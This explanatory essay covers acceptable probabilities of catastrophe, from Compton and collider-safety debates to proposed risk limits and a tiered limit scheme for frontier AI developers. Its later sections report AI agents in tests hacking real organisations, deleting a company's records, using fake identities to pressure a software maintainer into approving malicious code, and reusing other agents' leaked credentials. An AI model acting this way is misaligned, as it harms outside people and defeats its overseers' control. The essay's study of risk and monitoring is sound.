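In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton about the atomic bomb project. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. The "Compton constant" later proposed for AI takes its name from this episode.

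There are good reasons to doubt that anyone calculated such a figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found nothing in the 1946 paper that could be used to derive one. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

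Buck's account of Compton's remark is second-hand and appeared 14 years after the test, but Kent notes that Compton apparently never corrected it. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, and regarded a risk of about three in a million as the most he could accept in wartime. Horgan's retelling gives the number as one in three million, about a ninth of what Buck reported.

Bethe may have understated how much doubt there was in 1945. In a comment that Horgan prints, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject. Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, and it reached essentially the same conclusions.

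If Compton did set such a limit, he accepted a great deal of risk, because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945 and a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Yet in the same article, Buck quotes him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such chance.

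### What chance of destroying the Earth is acceptable

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. Two groups of them also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or noticeable numbers of stars.

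This evidence gives only an upper bound on the risk, so the true risk could be zero. Dar and colleagues put the chance of a rapid catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years below 2 × 10^-8. Busza and colleagues got bounds from 2 × 10^-11 to 10^-5, depending on their assumptions. The weakest bound in their first draft was 10^-4, and they called even that a comfortable margin of error.

Kent argued that none of the larger bounds was reassuring. If the true risk were as high as the bound of 2 × 10^-8, then with six billion people alive the expected number of deaths would be

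2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120

He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Someone averse to large disasters should regard a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the same expected number of certain deaths. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it absurd to multiply a tiny probability by the number of people who would die. The calculation looks strange because each person's risk would be only 2 in a billion per year, 1/500 of the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. The disagreement is about whether to judge the risk to each person or the risk to everyone together.

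To find an acceptable probability, Kent started from British policy on radioactive waste. It required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 10^-6 per year, in cases that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If a 10^-6 chance of killing about five people is the most one may accept, the same expected number of deaths for a global catastrophe gives

10^-6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 per year

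Kent then considered people not yet born. If the Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived a century, its destruction would prevent about 10^17 future lives. That is ten million times the number of people alive now, so the limit falls to about 10^-22 per year.

These results depend on debatable assumptions. The waste policy also had an absolute limit of 10^-5, and starting from that would give 10^-14. The step from 10^-15 to 10^-22 depends on how much future lives matter, which engineering cannot settle. Kent also accepts part of the objection that his limits ignore benefits. Basic science might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10^-15. But he replies that the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible, and a benefit can only justify a risk, not make it negligible.

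Some officials favoured an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10^-9 per year. The bound of 2 × 10^-8 over ten years would narrowly fail. Kent sees little sense in the test, since people don't normally accept an avoidable danger because an unavoidable one is larger. For AI that threatens the species, Price suggests a far looser limit of 1 in 10 million, based on the rate of serious accidents per airline flight. He calls this a very crude upper bound. For eight billion people it equals 800 expected deaths, and Price doesn't say whether the limit applies to each model, each year or all AI development.

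Kent advised agreeing on limits well before an experiment and involving experts with no stake in it. After he criticised their reassuring remarks, Busza and colleagues withdrew them. But Kent said that the US government had approved RHIC partly based on the original version, and that he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A limit such as 10^-15 raises another problem, because no scientific argument is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

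P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a lower estimate in the report would hardly change the result.

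| Risk according to the report | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 1.01 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-40 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |

The last row is plausible. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said at a conference that the probability of black holes from CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) destroying the Earth was below 10^-40.

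Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out or someone miscalculates. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons instead of the actual fifteen because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The Davis-Besse risk calculation failed in the same way because it left out corrosion.

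Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar and colleagues that RHIC was safe. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected for this by using the date the Earth formed, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10^-12 per year.

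Kent argued in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was also mistaken. They had reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. But a catastrophe can generally destroy a planet only after it has formed. If the danger is constant, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of lasting long enough for intelligent life to evolve, so the Earth's formation date cannot be used to estimate the danger. Three years later, Ord and colleagues still presented the correction as sound, though they warned that it might be flawed.

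One objection to their method, that a flaw could just as well mean the report overstated the risk, holds for moderate estimates, but when an estimate is close to zero, correcting nearly any error would raise it. Others worry that the argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about 10^-7.

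P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is usually little more than a guess. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues calculated how low this probability would have to be for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the overall probability of catastrophe must stay below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for assuming that without further argument.

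Separate lines of argument can strengthen a safety case. The LHC's safety analysis argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that they would lose their electric charge only if they also evaporated, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed certain stars. Bethe gave a second argument about the atmosphere in a 1946 article, reasoning that nuclear reactions around a bomb would be rarer than those inside stars, where even the important ones are extremely slow. As with backup software, though, a second argument adds much less if it relies on the same theory as the first.

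For an AI developer, the correction could easily outweigh the original estimate. Suppose a developer's safety case estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but reviewers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the case has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then about 5 × 10^-5, fifty times the developer's figure. Refining the original estimate would barely reduce this total. The developer would do better to have outsiders check the argument, or to add safeguards that would still work if the argument were wrong.

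## Proposals for probability limits on frontier AI

AI companies have begun to set limits before taking risks, as Kent advised for particle colliders. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could base these thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, or other criteria, and most have chosen capabilities. Several research groups have since proposed ways to include probabilities, and some have tried to calculate them.

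### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues consider a risk limit more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself rather than a rough proxy for it. Risk limits can also use the same unit for different dangers. A company that limits expected deaths can hold its cyber and biological safeguards to one standard, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow far more risk in one area than in the other. A risk limit also leaves companies free to find better safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

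The main drawback of probability limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers do not understand well how the models work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

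Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk to accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's capabilities to harm, and uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold. Staff can then test each new AI model against the threshold without estimating the risk again. The NRC similarly uses its safety goals to judge what it should require of nuclear plants in general.

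A company can also compare a risk estimate with the limit directly, which is how most other industries use such limits. This helps when a capability threshold is badly chosen or out of date. But Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a decision on the estimates alone while they remain unreliable. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. Without a veto, this is much weaker than the FAA's rule for rocket launches, since a company in a hurry could notify its board and carry on.

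Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has countless effects that its makers cannot foresee and should not have to answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count. For example, a limit could cover harm to users and harm by criminals who misuse a model, but not job losses from automation. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business year but miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

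Marginal limits also require deciding whether a company may include its competitors' expected models in the baseline. If companies may do this, each could justify a reckless release by predicting reckless releases by the others.

Other industries offer only limited guidance on what the probability limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year, a factor of 100,000. Few regulators have derived their limits from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Maritime regulators did, measuring benefits by company revenue, but an AI company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery made with its models.

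### Matching safeguards to capabilities

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a binding limit, which they call a risk tolerance. They translate it into pairs of measurable indicators. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through a model's score on a test, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches a score chosen by the company, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level, which the risk model determines from that score and the company's chosen risk tolerance.

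Their example, which they describe as fictional, uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, the company must protect it at security level 3, on a scale from a RAND report about preventing the theft of AI models. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The printed sentence refers to damage "below $500M", but it makes sense only as a limit on damage above that amount.)

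Campos and colleagues do not show a calculation connecting these figures, but invented numbers can illustrate how one would work. Suppose that if criminals stole a model with this score, there would be a 20% chance of such damage within a year. If theft were the only way to cause the damage, the company could accept an annual chance of theft of at most

0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 5%

If its next model raised the chance of damage after a theft to 50%, the permitted chance of theft would fall to 2%. The company would need better security even though its risk tolerance had stayed the same.

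Protecting a model from theft achieves little if customers can trick the released model into helping with attacks. Campos and colleagues therefore want control indicators for deployment as well, such as the number of conversations per month that get round the model's restrictions. For the most dangerous models, they also want positive evidence that the model will not cause harm itself. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could provide strong guarantees of this for large language models.

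If the safeguards fall short, the company has to pause development until they are good enough. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so Campos and colleagues expect developers will have to stay within their risk tolerance mostly by limiting what their models can do. That would be a major sacrifice for a company racing to build the most capable model.

The proposals are meant to reduce the burden on developers by having them do most of the safety work before the final training run. Developers can roughly predict a model's abilities from the amount of data and computing power they will use. They can therefore identify which thresholds the model is likely to cross and start early on security, which takes a long time to build. They also make these decisions before they are under pressure to meet a release date. Testing during training remains necessary because the predictions may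 be wrong and a model could escape control before training is finished.

The risk tolerance is a budget that a company divides among its models' capabilities. A company that specialises in coding, for example, might allot a larger share to cyberattacks. But if five companies each had a 1% tolerance for the $500 million scenario, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be about 4.9% per year. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total that society will accept from AI systems, and think regulators should ultimately set it. A regulator would then also have to divide that total among companies.

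### How researchers estimate the risk of a cyberattack

Both proposals depend on being able to get from a test score to a probability of harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for a scenario in which criminals attack a large American company. They divided the scenario into six factors, which multiply to give the expected damage per year:

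number of criminal groups × attacks per group per year × chance of gaining access through fake emails × chance of creating and installing malware × chance of then achieving their aims × damage per successful attack

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, as in a nuclear event tree.

The pilot study covered only the malware step. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that criminals without AI succeed at this step 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters. They then presented five Cybench exercises in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that exercise but none harder. They had 15 minutes per exercise to read the material, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise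 it.

| AI model available to the criminals | Chance of success at the malware step | Increase in expected damage if the other factors stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | – |
| A leading model of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30–35% | 20–40% |
| A model that can solve all of Cybench | 40–65% | 60–160% |

The last column comes from dividing each probability by 25%. In practice, AI could affect the other factors too. If it raised all six by 30%, the expected damage would be almost five times as high.

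Of the 20 experts invited to estimate these figures, only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood the task. The experts disagreed widely. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the middle row describes systems long out of date. The experts also assumed that the criminals could use the model's full abilities, so a complete estimate would have to include the chance that the criminals steal the model or get round its restrictions.

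*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies a fuller version of the method to nine kinds of attack. The researchers used records of past attacks to estimate the risk without AI. Nine experts then estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover more scenarios, the researchers also had language models stand in for experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. They then repeatedly drew random values from the range given for each factor and combined them into a distribution for the total risk.

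The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and systems that could do every task in the two benchmarks increased it significantly more. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, where a limit would matter most.

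The language models' estimates were generally lower than the human experts', with less uncertainty. A company that used such estimates to save time might therefore conclude that its models were safer than human experts believed. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They published the figures mainly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

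Errors in the individual factors can multiply into a large error in the total. If the estimates for all six factors in the criminal scenario were half their true values, the total would be too low by a factor of 64. Random errors partly cancel out, but a company could deliberately lower every factor. Lowering each by 20% would cut the total by about three quarters (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26), and none of the six estimates would look unreasonable. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, and add that regulators may have to produce their own estimates.

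Unlike pumps and valves, attackers also adapt. If a developer stops its model from helping with malware, criminals can use another company's model, choose a different kind of attack or keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Campos and colleagues propose that companies watch for external signs of change, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. This should catch gradual changes, but it gives little warning of an attack that nobody has tried before.

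The results may also be in the wrong form for a probability limit. The nine risk models express risk as expected damage per year, which has the same weakness as expected casualties for a rocket launch. An expected loss of $5 million per year could be a steady annual loss or a 1 in 100 annual chance of a $500 million disaster, so a company could not use it to check compliance with a 1% limit on the probability of that disaster.

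### What experts agree on

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They ran the survey in September and October 2024, inviting 379 people, mostly from an OECD expert network, of whom 166 took part.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
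| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
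| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted a limit on unacceptable risk, but as a group they took no position on whether exceeding it should automatically prevent a release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates. The experts also gave more support to using risk limits directly in release decisions than to using them to set capability thresholds, whereas Koessler and colleagues recommend the opposite priority.

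Private-sector participants were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk, rating the idea −0.08 on average, compared with 0.70 among the others. The private-sector group may have had only 12 people, since all the averages the paper reports for it in such comparisons are multiples of 1/12.

The survey has other weaknesses. It did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so it may have suggested that they are. The invited experts were not a random sample, and their opinions may have changed since 2024. The paper's chart also shows 116 participants who finished and 55 who did not, which adds up to 171 rather than 166, though the discrepancy is too small to affect the main results.

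Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that several practical questions were still open. Some companies treat a capability threshold as a reason to stop a release, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards, so outsiders struggle to compare their decisions. Companies also often leave no safety margin for tests that underestimate a model or for safeguards that users later bypass. Little is known about how companies decide to use new models internally, although they often use their most advanced systems internally first.

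There is also no agreed way to combine different risks into an overall judgment. Some industries let a reduction in one risk compensate for an increase in another, but it is hard to say how much protection against cyberattacks would make up for discrimination or a higher risk of biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A company that allows such trade-offs could exceed the limit for one risk and still declare its model acceptable.

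### Whether to estimate the chance of catastrophe at all

Researchers can count the victims and losses of cybercrime, but they have no such record for loss of control over a superintelligent AI. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control of such a system before they build it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after the limit that Arthur Compton supposedly applied before the first atomic test.

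The Compton constant is an estimate of risk. To turn it into a limit, someone would have to decide how high it may be and whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say there are no comparable past events to extrapolate from and no established theory to calculate with, so the estimates rest only on forecasters' opinions. A participant in a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey similarly complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

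Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can also hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 200, which neither expert believes, and it depends almost entirely on the first estimate. A board that saw only the average would not know that the experts disagreed by a factor of 1,000.

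Defenders of risk limits reply that companies cannot avoid judging what risk is acceptable. Setting a capability threshold requires the same judgment as setting a risk limit, but nobody has to state or defend it. If a company requires stronger security once a model scores 60% on Cybench, for example, it has accepted the risk from a model that scores 59% and lacks that security. Campos and colleagues say that developers already define their risk tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, in a way that most outsiders cannot understand.

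This is a good argument for making companies explain what risk they think their thresholds allow, but it doesn't show that their estimates will be accurate enough to enforce a limit. Estimates for common crimes such as fraud and ransomware could become accurate enough, because researchers can compare their forecasts with recorded losses and correct them. They can't correct forecasts about losing control of an AI system this way, at least until there are precursors to count. For that risk, a regulator could follow the FAA's approach to evacuation equipment and require particular safeguards without asking for a probability.

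## A tiered set of limits worked through for one AI developer

A worked example of tiered limits helps show which limits a developer could prove it meets and which it could only claim to meet. The numbers are illustrative. The limits cover total risk rather than marginal risk, and they include both harm a model causes by itself and harm people cause with its help. ALARP still applies below each limit.

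### Four tiers of harm

| Tier | Harm | Limit for the whole industry, per year | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access to someone's computer systems, without lasting harm | 1 event | The uncounted precursors at Buncefield |
| 2 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | 10^-4 | HSE's criterion for major industrial sites and the NRC's limit on core damage |
| 3 | Mass casualties, taken here as 5,000 or more deaths | 10^-6 | A risk-neutral line drawn from tier 2 |
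| 4 | Irreversible loss of human control over AI systems | 10^-8 | Aviation's steps between grades of severity |

Tier 1 requires developers to count their precursors. Nobody counted how often the gauge stuck at Buncefield. The limit is one event per year, so a regulator would notice fairly soon if the industry exceeded it. This limit is consistent with tier 2 as long as no more than one intrusion in 10,000 leads to a tier 2 accident.

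The definition of tier 2 comes from American state law. Its limit of 10^-4 per year for the whole industry is stricter than HSE's criterion, which is 2 × 10^-4 per year for a single site. The Dutch line allows each facility 4 × 10^-7, but 250 facilities at that limit would also add up to 10^-4. A much lower limit would be hard to support with evidence, and the NRC's advisory committee had the same doubt about reactors.

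For tier 3, a risk-neutral line allows accidents that kill 100 times as many people to happen 1/100 as often, which gives a limit of 10^-6. The FAA's limits also fall by a factor of 100 with each grade of severity. A line as steep as the Dutch one would give a limit of 10^-8, and a developer would have even less hope of producing evidence that it met that limit.

The tier 4 limit is the least well founded. Dividing the tier 3 limit by another 100 gives 10^-8 per year, while Price suggests 10^-7 for AI that threatens the species, and Kent's reasoning about colliders led to 10^-15. If loss of control killed all eight billion people, a probability of 10^-8 per year would mean 80 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.005 for an accident with 5,000 deaths at the tier 3 limit. Since no developer could demonstrate any of these figures, 10^-8 is only a design goal, and developers comply by having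 specific safeguards in place. Aviation and rocketry suggest two: no single failure may lead to loss of control, and any model capable of that much harm needs a dependable means of shutdown.

These tiers leave out serious harms such as an accident that kills ten people, which a full scheme would have to cover. The boundaries between tiers also need care. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, investigated four incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of a hacking exercise, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. That incident belongs in tier 1 only if the company could restore the records and nobody misused the data.

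### Dividing the tier 2 limit

Five developers share the tier 2 limit equally. Each divides its share equally between training and deployment, and then divides the training half among 20 runs a year:

10^-4 ÷ 5 = 2 × 10^-5 per developer

2 × 10^-5 ÷ 2 = 10^-5 for training

10^-5 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^-7 per training run

The training share also covers tests of the models. The deployment share covers internal use and release for every model in use, including old ones. A model whose weights the developer has published would use up part of that share indefinitely.

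Even if each developer keeps to 5 × 10^-7 per run and 10^-5 for deployment, the industry's total risk still depends on how many developers and runs there are.

| Developers | Runs per developer | Industry total if the limits stay the same | Limit per run needed to keep the total at 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-7 |
| 5 | 200 | 5.5 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-8 |
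| 10 | 200 | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 2.5 × 10^-8 |

Redividing the budget whenever a company enters the market would keep the total fixed but give existing developers a reason to oppose new entrants. A regulator could instead reserve part of the budget for new entrants from the start.

A limit per run also invites disputes over what counts as a run, since a company could split one long run into ten and claim ten allowances. The annual share should therefore be the binding limit, with the figure per run used for planning. The company could then give half of its training share, 5 × 10^-6, to its largest run and leave about 2.6 × 10^-7 for each of the other 19. The smaller runs would still count toward the annual share. When OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August 2026 after introducing new safety requirements, it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

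A deeper objection to the split between training and deployment is that decisions at one stage affect the risk at another. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases that treat the stages of a model's life separately for this reason. Suppose a change in training makes a model's written reasoning less revealing. The training run itself may be no more dangerous, but staff who monitor the model after release will find it harder to catch misbehaviour. The developer would have to count that extra risk against its deployment share before starting the run.

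### What clean runs can prove

Suppose each run has a probability p of causing a tier 2 accident. The chance that n independent runs all pass without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n runs without an accident, an observer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about

3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the developers would need six million runs without a tier 2 accident to support a limit of 5 × 10^-7. At 100 runs a year between them, that would take 60,000 years.

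A developer might hope to do better by counting something smaller than a training run. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, records of what its models did in tests and training, and found nothing as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. None of the four was a tier 2 accident. By the rule of three, the upper bound is about 6 × 10^-9 per transcript, which looks far better than the limit requires. But the next 481 million transcripts would have an upper bound of

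481 million × 6 × 10^-9 ≈ 3 accidents

A year without an accident can rule out only average rates above about three accidents a year, however finely the developer divides its record.

The rule also assumes that the developer would have noticed any accident. Anthropic first searched for transcripts with signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set that included the fourth incident. A tier 2 accident would be harder to miss than an intrusion, but someone would still have to trace the damage back to a model.

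The industry would need three years without an intrusion to demonstrate that it meets even the tier 1 limit, but a regulator can recognise a violation much sooner. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed its four incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test, and its agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together these make at least six intrusions, when the limit is one a year. If the true average were one a year, the chance of six or more independent intrusions in a year would be about 0.06%.

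The six cases were not independent, because the same outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments in five of them, and misconfigurations left those environments connected to the internet. The developers' separate shares did not protect against a fault at their common supplier. One such fault could use up several allowances at once, like the stuck pressure sensor in the chemical plant.

### Precursors in the July 2026 tests

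The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published unusually detailed figures on such precursors. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. Each model worked as an agent, taking many steps without human guidance, and tried to break into a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people or organisations.

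In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
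| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 7%, by the rule of three |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, except where the table gives the rule of three. They are too narrow because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, so even the one run with an OpenAI model depended partly on a different model. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval for all models would widen to roughly 3% to 23%.

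The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI gave the agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and did not tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed. These figures are a poor guide to how often a released model would do the same for an ordinary customer. They are more relevant to testing, since AISI describes its settings as common practice in evaluations of frontier models.

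Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) gives a much lower rate for Anthropic's first review: three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or one in 47,000. One of those incidents involved four runs, so counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate. Anthropic also selected runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but Claude may never have had access in most of them. AISI's rate of one run in 12 and Anthropic's rate of one in 47,000 therefore measure different things. For a tier 1 limit, counting intrusions per year across all of a developer's work is safer than choosing a rate per run.

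Precursors can still make the tier 2 limit easier to test. Suppose a training run's share had to cover one test like AISI's, and two barriers stood between an unsanctioned action and a disaster. If each barrier missed one dangerous action in 400, independently of the other, the probability of disaster would be

0.082 × 1/400 × 1/400 ≈ 5 × 10^-7

This just meets the limit. By the rule of three, demonstrating a miss rate of 1 in 400 takes 1,200 trials without a miss, so the developer could test both barriers with 2,400 trials instead of six million runs. AISI's results fall far short of this standard. They include 19 unsanctioned actions, none of which caused serious harm. Even if the actions were independent, this shows only that fewer than about one in six such actions causes serious harm. AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm, with no technical barrier that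 would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### When work cannot stop at once

A monitor can break down while the AI system it watches is in use. Tests can usually stop immediately, so they need no exception. AISI, for example, ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Stopping is harder if customers depend on a service, or if an agent is halfway through changing a company's systems and stopping would leave them unusable.

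For such cases, the scheme borrows the method reactor operators use to calculate repair times. Suppose a developer's deployed models pose a risk of 10^-5 per year, its full deployment share, and losing a monitor raises this to 10^-3. If the permitted increase in probability is 10^-6, work may continue for

10^-6 ÷ (10^-3 − 10^-5) ≈ 0.001 years, or about nine hours

The scheme also adopts the nuclear ceiling of 10^-3 per year on the risk during an exception.

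The nine hours begin when the monitor fails, whether or not anyone has noticed. AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, until security staff spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests live. In the example, three days at the higher risk would add about 8 × 10^-6 to the risk, eight times the permitted increase. A developer therefore needs to detect a failed monitor quickly, just as airlines need to check backup systems for hidden faults.

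The engineer on duty may start the nine hours only if the failed safeguard is on a list that the developer and regulator agreed on in advance, and the replacement measures on that list are in place. An extension needs approval from someone outside the project whose pay does not depend on its schedule, such as a safety officer who reports to the board. That person should check the replacement measures before approving more time, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse, and record the reasons immediately.

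The safety officer may allow up to another 10^-6, and only the regulator may allow more. If the regulator doesn't answer in time, the work stops. Outside bodies can be slow. For example, AISI halted its tests on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI about the two actions by OpenAI's model until 3 August.

Every exception has to count against the developer's annual share. If the developer compared each one only with the limit of 10^-6, it could take one every week and add 5.2 × 10^-5 of risk in a year, more than two and a half times its share for training and deployment. With a single budget, a developer that already uses its full share has to make room for each exception, for example by cancelling two training runs, which frees 10^-6. That gives managers who want their next model on time a strong reason to keep the monitors working.

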